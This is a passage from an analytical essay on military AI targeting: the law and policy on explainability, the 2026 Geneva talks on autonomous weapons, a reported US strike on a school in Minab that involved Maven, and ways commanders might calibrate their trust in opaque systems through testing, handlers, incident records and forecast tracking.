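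NATO's principle comes closest in name to a right to an explanation. It requires AI to "be appropriately understandable and transparent", which a government could probably satisfy with test reports and audits. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's rulebook on dependable AI, goes a little further for a commander's purposes. It puts into practice a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system's outputs as well as the system itself, and that designers must include ways to achieve this. It covers AI across defence, so it applies to a targeting aid even if the aid isn't a weapon. But it creates duties within the ministry and gives nobody outside a right to see the reasons for a strike.

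Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that governments have been moving away from explainability. NATO's revised strategy kept explainability as a principle but set no goals for achieving it, and the US-led Political Declaration doesn't mention it. The declaration calls for transparent methods, data sources and documentation, which in his view describes a model's parts rather than the model itself. He is right about the wording, but the declaration addresses reliance more directly than he suggests. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve AI systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, though it includes no similar provision for officers who reject good advice.

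The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it imposes no enforceable duty on them. If a company sells the same language model to the public and to an army, the act can apply to the public product but not to the army's use of the model.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed to work for two years on an instrument about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling its legal status, according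 to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The conference didn't start treaty negotiations. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the participants settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The Red Cross regretted the result and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

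Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect a commander who uses Maven, because a person still approves the strike. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons and treated decision-support systems as harmless aids. They think these systems can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. A treaty could therefore ban a drone that attacks without approval but not restrict a staff that approves 100 target nominations a day without looking at them.

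### Sullivan's case for explanations

The older law of armed conflict might give commanders a firm right to an explanation even if none of these texts does. Sullivan argues that its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions each depend on a person's judgement, and that a person can't judge properly from the output of a black box.

On distinction, he thinks AI may do well with obvious military targets. Civilians are harder to judge because they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The US Navy's legal handbook states that international law does not define direct participation, and that combatants must make an "honest determination" from the facts available. If software gives a man a score of 0.90 for being a fighter, based on his phone contacts, a commander who sees only the score lacks the facts to make that determination.

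Proportionality requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. Sullivan cites Canada's position that commanders need an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what an attack will contribute, and Germany's position that abstract calculations of military advantage aren't possible. If software made the comparison, the commander wouldn't know what value it had given to either one.

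Precautions include verifying the target and taking "constant care" to spare civilians. Sullivan writes that verification is difficult when a commander doesn't know what information the system based its recommendation on or how it weighed that information.

That last sentence contains two requirements, and the first is much easier to defend. Verification clearly requires information about the target, but it is less clear that the commander also needs to know how the software weighed that information. Suppose software nominates a truck as a missile launcher, mostly because of an old location record. An analyst recognises launch tubes in the footage and sends a second drone, which confirms them. The commander now has good reasons to believe that the truck is a launcher, though none of them is why the software nominated it. Conversely, a fully explained model might nominate a building because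 a database lists it as a barracks, and the explanation would be true even if the entry was ten years out of date.

So a lawful strike does not always require an explanation of the software's reasoning, and an explanation alone does not make a strike lawful. Sullivan's argument is strongest when nobody can check the software's conclusion independently, such as when a model infers from hundreds of weak signals that a man is a fighter. The commander can then rely only on the software's test record and on its explanation, if that explanation accurately reflects how the software reached its conclusion.

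Armed forces can avoid the problem for proportionality by not letting software weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They will still use it to estimate civilian harm, and the commander needs to know the assumptions behind those estimates. An estimate of three people in a building may be right at midnight but badly wrong on a weekday morning.

### Relying on a tested instrument

Soldiers already depend on instruments they can't explain. A pilot who fires at a radar contact may know very little about signal processing, and no court would expect the pilot to explain it. International tribunals have judged attacks by asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. On this view, a commander may rely on an opaque system if good tests show that it works.

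Wood thinks soldiers mainly need to predict when a system will work, and he argues that being able to predict this is also enough for ethical and legal use. He thinks requiring explainability could do harm by becoming a "check box", with armies treating a system as permissible because it produces explanations. As an example, he attributes the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner to poor teamwork between people and machines, not to an opaque system.

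His argument assumes that developers act in good faith, review new weapons for legality and set targeting parameters conservatively, accepting more missed targets in exchange for fewer mistaken ones. Many of his examples are weapons with clear physical targets, such as incoming missiles or fighter aircraft in a dogfight, where he expects few mistakes in identifying the target. Sullivan's hardest case is a person whose status depends on behaviour. The two are often discussing different systems, so both can be right.

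A good test record also can't excuse a commander from looking at the target. Suppose tests in matching conditions show that 95% of the buildings a system nominates are military. An analyst then notices play markings on the ground beside one of them. If such markings appear at one in 1,000 real military targets and at half of the buildings nominated by mistake, the chance that this building is military is

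(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 4%.

The numbers in this example are invented. The system is as accurate as its tests showed, yet it would still be unreasonable to rely on it here. To find this out, the analyst needed a recent picture and time to look at it, but didn't need to know how the software worked.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for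 a death toll of at least 168. The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Commercial satellite images show separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. The images establish that the building had openly been a school for years.

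The reason US forces attacked the school is less certain, because the account comes from anonymous officials involved in an internal investigation that the Pentagon hasn't released. Many outlets have repeated the account, but they all rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so their articles add little evidence. The officials said that the main military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. Staff fed the uncorrected entry into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

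According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. But the school's walls and play markings were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than that or too poor to show such details, or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. The staff needed newer images in the first case, and somebody to study the ones they had in the second.

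### What part AI played

Asking whether AI "caused" the strike combines separate questions about how the school was labeled and how it was selected as a target. The wrong label predates Maven's role and came from a database entry that people had failed to correct. The officials' account doesn't establish that a computer-vision model classified the school as a military building. It is also unclear whether an algorithm ranked the school among the first day's targets or staff did so with Maven's help. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

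The officials did say that some personnel at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They couldn't say why people expected this. If the officials are right, this was a harmful kind of automation bias that better accuracy figures would not have corrected. The staff may have had a realistic idea of how well Maven recognised vehicles, but they trusted it to do a check that, as far as anyone has shown, it didn't do. They could then take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data was sound.

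Speed probably mattered too. With Maven, staff took several minutes to do work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People ordered an overwhelming attack, but software made it easier to carry out without the usual pauses in which someone might have noticed the school.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could also have noticed the error. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways of striking it. Hegseth had cut them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. None of their members reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews weren't compulsory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have caught the error. Any review would have been hurried, because one person working seven 12-hour days could have given 1,000 targets only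 about five minutes each.

Technical explainability might not have helped here. A faithful explanation of why Maven displayed the school as a target would presumably have been that the database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site, which it did. The display needed to show when someone had last confirmed the entry. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function could prevent a repeat, although an officer who expects it to catch everything would be making the earlier mistake again.

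The legal findings don't depend on how the software worked. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another, at Lamerd, were war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's 18-page report isn't binding but could support later cases in international courts. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

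The 1977 protocol has a specific rule for schools. If there is doubt about whether one is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The Pentagon's law of war manual adopted a similar presumption for civilian objects in 2023. But the presumption helps only if someone has doubts, and nothing prompted the staff to doubt a database entry that showed no uncertainty and reached them through software they trusted.

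### The records an investigation would need

To find out how much AI contributed, investigators would need more than the software's own logs.

| Record | Question it would answer |
| --- | --- |
| Edit history of the database entry, and the 2019 note | Who knew that the site had changed, and why did the entry stay the same? |
| The images that staff used, with their dates | Could a careful person have seen the school? |
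| Maven's version, inputs and outputs for the site | Did an algorithm recommend the school, rank it or only display it? |
| Access logs | Who opened the file, when and for how long? |
| Training material and contracts | Why did staff expect Maven to flag old data? |
| Legal opinion and estimate of civilian harm | What did the commander know when approving the strike? |
| Orders on deadlines and staffing | Who decided how much checking there would be time for? |

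The American traceability principle covers part of the third row and perhaps the fifth. A military with perfect records of its models could still be unable to explain Minab, since the most important errors may be in the first and last rows. Investigators also need the software as it was in February. If they ran the site through Maven today, the new function might flag the school, but that wouldn't show what the staff saw at the time.

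Members of Congress have asked for some of this. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed further questions about AI targeting and civilian protection. The Pentagon's inspector general, who issued findings in May on the civilian-harm programme, could also ask for the records.

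Chapa and Mysyshyn testified on 16 September at a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) as an examination of the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped. The commission is a House body that cannot pass legislation, so it could put the problem on record but not require the Pentagon to address it.

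Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly finished for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and it does not appear to have been released by late November. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The department still describes the investigation as ongoing, so it could delay that deadline by not declaring the report complete. The Senate's draft has a similar aim, and neither provision was law in October.

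### Trust before a strike and accountability after it

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind states, and a commander must apply them to the particular target before a strike. They set no minimum accuracy for a system, no maximum age for its data and no limit on how many nominations one officer may approve in an hour. The policies on understanding and training are also meant to work before the strike, by giving officers realistic expectations of a system. Their usual standard is "appropriate", and the institutions that wrote the policies decide what that means. At Minab, people reportedly misunderstood what Maven checked, even though a principle about understanding AI had been in place for six years.

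The rules do much less about officers who reject good advice. A commander who spares a valid target because he or she distrusts the machine that nominated it has usually broken no law. Rejecting advice could be unlawful, but only when following it would protect civilians by holding fire or choosing a safer attack. Suppose software reliably detects people whom analysts miss, and it warns that there are children in a building. The duty to take feasible precautions would make it hard to justify ignoring the warning just because it came from an algorithm.

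Accountability after a strike has a firmer legal basis, since states must investigate possible war crimes and commanders can't transfer their responsibility to software. In practice, it depends on whether anyone saved the records and whether the department that carried out the strike releases them. Disclosure also affects trust. Over 100,000 people use Maven, and some may share the belief about stale data that investigators reportedly found at Central Command. Unless the Pentagon has told them what went wrong at Minab, they have little reason to correct that belief.

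## Grounds for trust when a system cannot be explained

A recent photograph could have shown the staff that the building at Minab was a school. Advice on how to fight a campaign is much harder to check, especially when it contradicts what experienced officers have learned. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask how a commander could be justified in trusting such advice when nobody can explain the AI system that gave it. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at US Army Cyber Command.

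Hill and Blair use the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War, as their model. General Ulysses Grant planned to march his army deep into enemy territory, abandon its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. General William Sherman, an able commander, expected disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair think advanced AI will propose plans that look as reckless to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman, and that some of those plans will be right.

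They expect this because AI can find faint patterns in huge amounts of data and can learn by playing against itself, without copying human habits. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that masters thought was a mistake but that proved pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that the more original a plan is, the less it will resemble the doctrine and historical examples that officers use to make sense of plans. An explanation that officers could follow might then sound plausible without reflecting how the system chose the plan, and in war they would have no time to find out. Teaching officers to be more sceptical doesn't solve this. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and slowed down as they questioned the system's logic.

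War differs from Go in ways that weaken the analogy. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play enormous numbers of games and learn which strange moves work. Nobody can replay a war, and what a program learns in a simulator may not work in a real one. Both examples are also famous because they succeeded, so they don't show how often strange moves fail.

An original plan can be easy to understand. Grant's was easy to state, and Sherman could have examined its riskiest assumption, that an army could manage without a protected supply line. A commander can check what a plan assumes about fuel, bridges and enemy reserves without knowing how the software produced it. Checking these assumptions would catch many bad plans, but it wouldn't help much with a plan whose advantage came from thousands of small interactions.

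### Brilliant advice or a serious error

Suppose a hypothetical system proposes 1,000 plans. Experienced officers think 70 of them look badly wrong, but 20 of those are brilliant and the other 50 are serious errors. Without other information, a plan that looks wrong has about a 29% chance of being brilliant. The system's record on ordinary plans hardly helps officers judge such plans, because the chance would still be 29% even if the system were right about all of the other 930.

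Hill and Blair's solution comes from the artillery, where a mission proceeds only when independently calculated firing data match. In "calibration by consensus", several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, and a recommendation reaches the commander only if they agree. In "calibration by disagreement", conflicting answers are a sign of possible bias or bad data and bring in a person to investigate. (Neither is calibration in the sense of matching a person's trust to a system's reliability.)

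How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. In the table, a second system reviews the 70 strange plans and endorses 12 of the 20 brilliant ones.

| | Brilliant plans endorsed (of 20) | Errors endorsed (of 50) | Chance that an endorsed plan is brilliant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second system rarely makes the same errors | 12 | 5 | 71% |
| Second system makes half of the same errors | 12 | 25 | 32% |

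The cross-check is very valuable in the first row and almost useless in the second. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but they give no evidence that systems built this way would err independently. In a real headquarters the systems would probably also read the same databases. However many there were, they could all have accepted the entry that listed the Minab school as a Revolutionary Guard site. Artillery cross-checks have this weakness too, since two crews who correctly calculate firing data for the wrong coordinates will agree.

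The second system also fails to endorse eight brilliant plans. These may well be the most original ones, because the other systems won't endorse a plan that only the best system can find. The eight plans go to a human reviewer, who already thinks they look wrong. Hill and Blair compare this step to gunners correcting their aim after they see where the first shell lands. But gunners can see their error, while the reviewer learns only that the two AI systems disagree, not which one is wrong.

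Hill and Blair mention that Sherman went along with Grant because he knew and trusted him. Most alternatives to explanation try to give commanders a similar basis for trusting a system, through tests or experience.

### Tests that state where a system may be used

Testers can certify a system for particular conditions. A certificate for a launcher detector might cover two named sensors, clear weather and views from directly above, and require an analyst to identify the target unaided in all other cases. The commander then only needs to check whether the certificate covers today's conditions. A limit like this would have helped with the experimental Air Force program that still reported 90% confidence when the sensor and angle changed.

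The list can include only conditions that testers thought of, and an enemy will try to create others. Somebody in the unit also has to notice when conditions have changed. Very rare failures may not show up in any affordable number of trials. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a list for a campaign plan.

Scientists at two US national laboratories, Sandia and Los Alamos, have designed a standard way to report such evidence. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) rate a system for a particular task on five dimensions, each from level 1 (not addressed) to level 4 (comprehensive). They consider level 4 aspirational for most systems. The two middle levels require roughly the following.

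| Dimension | Level 2 (basic) | Level 3 (systematic) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Known results on a similar task | Systematic results on the task itself, with an estimate of uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness | At least one measurement of each | Several measurements, and users know when not to use the system |
| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how outputs arise | Users have an approximate but faithful idea |
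| Safety and security | Protections that users can't verify | Protections from trusted parties, and attempts by testers to misuse the system |
| Usability | A working interface and some training or documentation | Formal usability tests and full training |

The performance level describes how well people know a system's performance, not how good it is. A detector known to be right half the time can therefore outrank an untested one that is right 95% of the time. This ranking is sensible because a commander can find safe uses for a mediocre system with known limits, but the commander has to read the level alongside the accuracy figure. The Air Force program would probably have been at level 2 for its new sensor, since its developers knew only how it did on a similar task. Showing "90%, level 2" on a screen would have been a better warning than showing "90%" alone.

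A system that proposes strategies nobody can check would get level 1 for performance, which covers cases where performance is "unknown or unknowable". The model would show the commander that evidence is missing, but it can't provide any. Steinmetz and colleagues also expect developers to use the model to describe their own systems to users, and a developer selling a product has an obvious reason to rate it too highly.

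### Watching a system fail

People can learn a system's limits by using it on cases it gets wrong. In a training session, analysts might review images in which the detector sometimes labels a crane as a launcher, and learn the right answer after each decision. The skin-lesion experiment suggests that the failures should illustrate a specific weakness.

Training with too many failures may teach analysts to reject good nominations, for example if 40 of 100 cases are wrong in training but only 5 in 100 are wrong in service. The Australian trainees who heard that their labels might be wrong apparently ignored the labels. One remedy is to hold a session of only failures, then another with errors at a realistic rate. Neither session would prepare analysts for failures that the trainers don't know about.

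Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on his comparison with working animals to propose a much longer apprenticeship, in which people who use opaque AI become like the handlers of military dogs. They would be present while developers train the system, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break the system themselves. In the field they would decide whether it is safe to use, and afterwards they would help technicians find out what went wrong.

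The handler is responsible for what the system does. An officer can order the handler to use it for a task, but the handler must stop a strike that would endanger too many civilians. The officer therefore relies on the judgement of someone who knows the system well, which is closer to Sherman's trust in Grant than relying on any test score would be.

Wood notes that software, unlike a dog, can be networked, so one fault can affect many weapons at once. He also notes that soldiers can become too attached to machines. One soldier brought in a bomb-disposal robot in tears and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests keeping the AI program while treating the machine it runs on as expendable. He accepts that even an experienced handler can't be sure what a system will do in a new environment.

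Updates are a bigger problem for Wood's proposal. When US forces had detection software retrained overnight for Ukraine, anyone who had developed a feel for the old version was in effect working with a different system. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining, which would help, but few armies would delay an urgent fix until handlers had learned the new version. His scheme would also be impossible for most of Maven's 100,000 users, though each headquarters could have a few handlers.

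Operators also need feedback to develop an accurate feel for a system. A handler can usually see when a dog is frightened, but a detector can display 90% confidence for a kind of object that was not in its training data. Operators who rarely find out whether a truck identified as a launcher really was one may become more confident without becoming more accurate. Relying on a feel for the system therefore suits a drone that one unit uses every day much better than a system for strategic advice that a commander consults a few times in a war.

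### Incident records and officers responsible for AI

A unit loses its experience when its people move to other posts. In April 2025, CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, recommended remedies including responsible-AI officers and records of AI incidents.

Pooling records lets a force notice failures that are too rare for any one unit to recognise. If a detector makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 nominations, a unit that handles 200 a month will see it about once every five months and may dismiss it as a fluke. Twenty such units together will see it about four times a month. A useful entry includes the image, the conditions and the software version. The force also needs to count nominations without incidents so that it can calculate a failure rate.

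These records will mostly contain errors that people caught. A launcher that the software missed usually leaves no entry, and neither does a mistaken strike that nobody investigates. Analysts may also not report near misses if doing so gets them into trouble. The 2019 note about the Minab site shows that even a correct record doesn't help targeting staff if it is in a system that isn't connected to the one they rely on.

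A responsible-AI officer could make sure that reports reach other units and that commanders know about software changes. But an officer who can only advise will have little influence on a commander who wants 100 targets by morning. The officer would need the authority to suspend a system, and some protection if they do so.

### Measuring soldiers' trust in weapons

These measures will calibrate users' trust only if someone checks how they affect those users. The Pentagon founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop methods for this. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's work on weapons. Army researchers collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a table-top wargame to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots.

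Existing trust questionnaires come mostly from research on civilians or inexperienced young personnel, so the researchers wrote a new one. Soldiers chose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as providing covering fire or avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers vary together, and found four groups. Three were about following the mission plan, danger, and how the machine compares with a soldier. The fourth was odd because its questions expressed trust but counted in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

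Even a questionnaire that measured trust perfectly could fail to show how much people rely on a system. A soldier who distrusts a drone may use it because the platoon leader says to, and the West Point cadets relied on AI less than their trust scores suggested. Mezzacappa and colleagues therefore also observed behaviour. They spent a month with soldiers during an exercise, put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and gave operators body cameras. They also measured reliance directly in a virtual exercise with 26 soldiers, but they don't report the results.

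At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers used a drone in three groups with different levels of success. This comes close to testing whether trust follows performance, but the event ended when all three drones had broken. Soldiers who trusted the drones less after that would have been responding to good evidence. These soldiers also operated weapons themselves, so the results may not apply to commanders who approve other people's nominations.

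### The Pentagon's independent testers

Commanders rarely see test data, so they also need reason to believe the people who report it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. The armed services have their own testers, but former Pentagon acquisition chief William LaPlante thinks the Air Force's test centre may lack the clout to get faults fixed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

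In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he cited a review that had found redundant and non-essential functions slowing the delivery of weapons, and expected savings of more than $300 million a year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, gives figures that show the effect of the cuts.

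| | Before the cuts | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

Other counts put the original staff at 82 civilians (the Pentagon's own figure in 2025) or 126 authorised posts (Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). The first cut removed more than 60% on any of these counts. The number of programmes also fell, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. Even so, there were almost four programmes for every civilian post after the partial recovery, compared with three before the first cut.

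In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the main fast-track category, the kind of route that suits quickly changing software. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes outside their expertise, and GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it didn't identify a weapon that had. The figures cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how many people the office has for testing AI. The services may also test some AI systems well without the office.

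Hegseth has said that the department means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Waiting years for a useful system does endanger soldiers, but a commander who receives an untested system takes on part of the acquisition risk, often without knowing how large it is. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Maven was due to start sending combatant commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. Commanders who receive such intelligence have a greater need for independent testing of the system that produces it.

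The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website. Readers now need a defence department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), although the law requires the office to publish them. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. This is a serious concern, because an enemy would benefit from knowing which netting defeats a detector. Officers with a card can still read the reports, so the change harms outside researchers and voters more than it harms commanders. But outside scrutiny helps keep testers honest, and the department could have removed the sensitive details and published the rest.

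In a separate report, GAO recommended that the department change its test policies to involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The department fully accepted 7 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted 5. Repeated testing is particularly important for AI models, which may change every few weeks.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Even better testers would need a way to judge whether a system's advice is correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration compares a person's trust with how often advice is correct, and so assumes that somebody can tell what is correct. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and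 suffers a head injury. The advice was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience may have been better.

Benk and Sokol think calibration works in "small worlds", where people know the options and possible outcomes. In "large worlds", they may not even know the options. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, applies a similar distinction to military planning. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle with a right answer, but the enemy's intentions may be a mystery without one. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a coincidence in the data. We can't tell whether Grant's plan at Vicksburg was the best, even though it succeeded, because nobody knows how a more cautious campaign would have ended.

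One answer is to define the problem more precisely, by giving each outcome a value and calculating the best decision. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once people have settled what the problem is. They are right about whole strategies, but their objection does not apply to most targeting decisions. They accept calibration for well-defined problems, and whether the truck beside the warehouse is a launcher is a question with a definite answer.

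For strategic decisions, Pfaff would judge people and software together over repeated cycles, by whether they notice what matters, produce plausible explanations and correct course when events prove them wrong. They don't have to succeed every time, he argues, just as predators only have to catch enough prey to survive. This is a better standard than the accuracy of a model on its own, but it is so vague that a staff doing badly can always claim to be adapting.

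Staffs can judge the reliability of an unexplained system more precisely by recording its forecasts. Even a plan that nobody can explain depends on some predictions that can be checked, such as whether a road will carry tanks or whether the enemy's reserves will take two days to arrive. The staff can write down the probability the system gives for each of these beforehand and record what happens. If events that the system rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time over several hundred forecasts, the commander has some reason to believe the next forecast. Staffs can build up these records in exercises and small operations long before anyone needs advice on a campaign.

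This seems the best reply to the objection, but only a partial one. Good forecasts about roads and reserves don't show that the plan has the right goal. Nobody can check forecasts of what would happen under a plan the commander rejects, and an unprecedented decision, such as a first use of nuclear weapons, has no earlier cycles to learn from.

A commander in that position can test part of the plan before deciding whether to trust the system or ignore it. Benk and Sokol list small steps, alongside relying on advice, as a way of coping with uncertainty. The commander can start with the part of a strange plan that is easiest to reverse, such as moving a brigade without committing it, and see whether the enemy reacts as the system predicted. Grant's plan was harder to test this way once his army had given up its supply lines.
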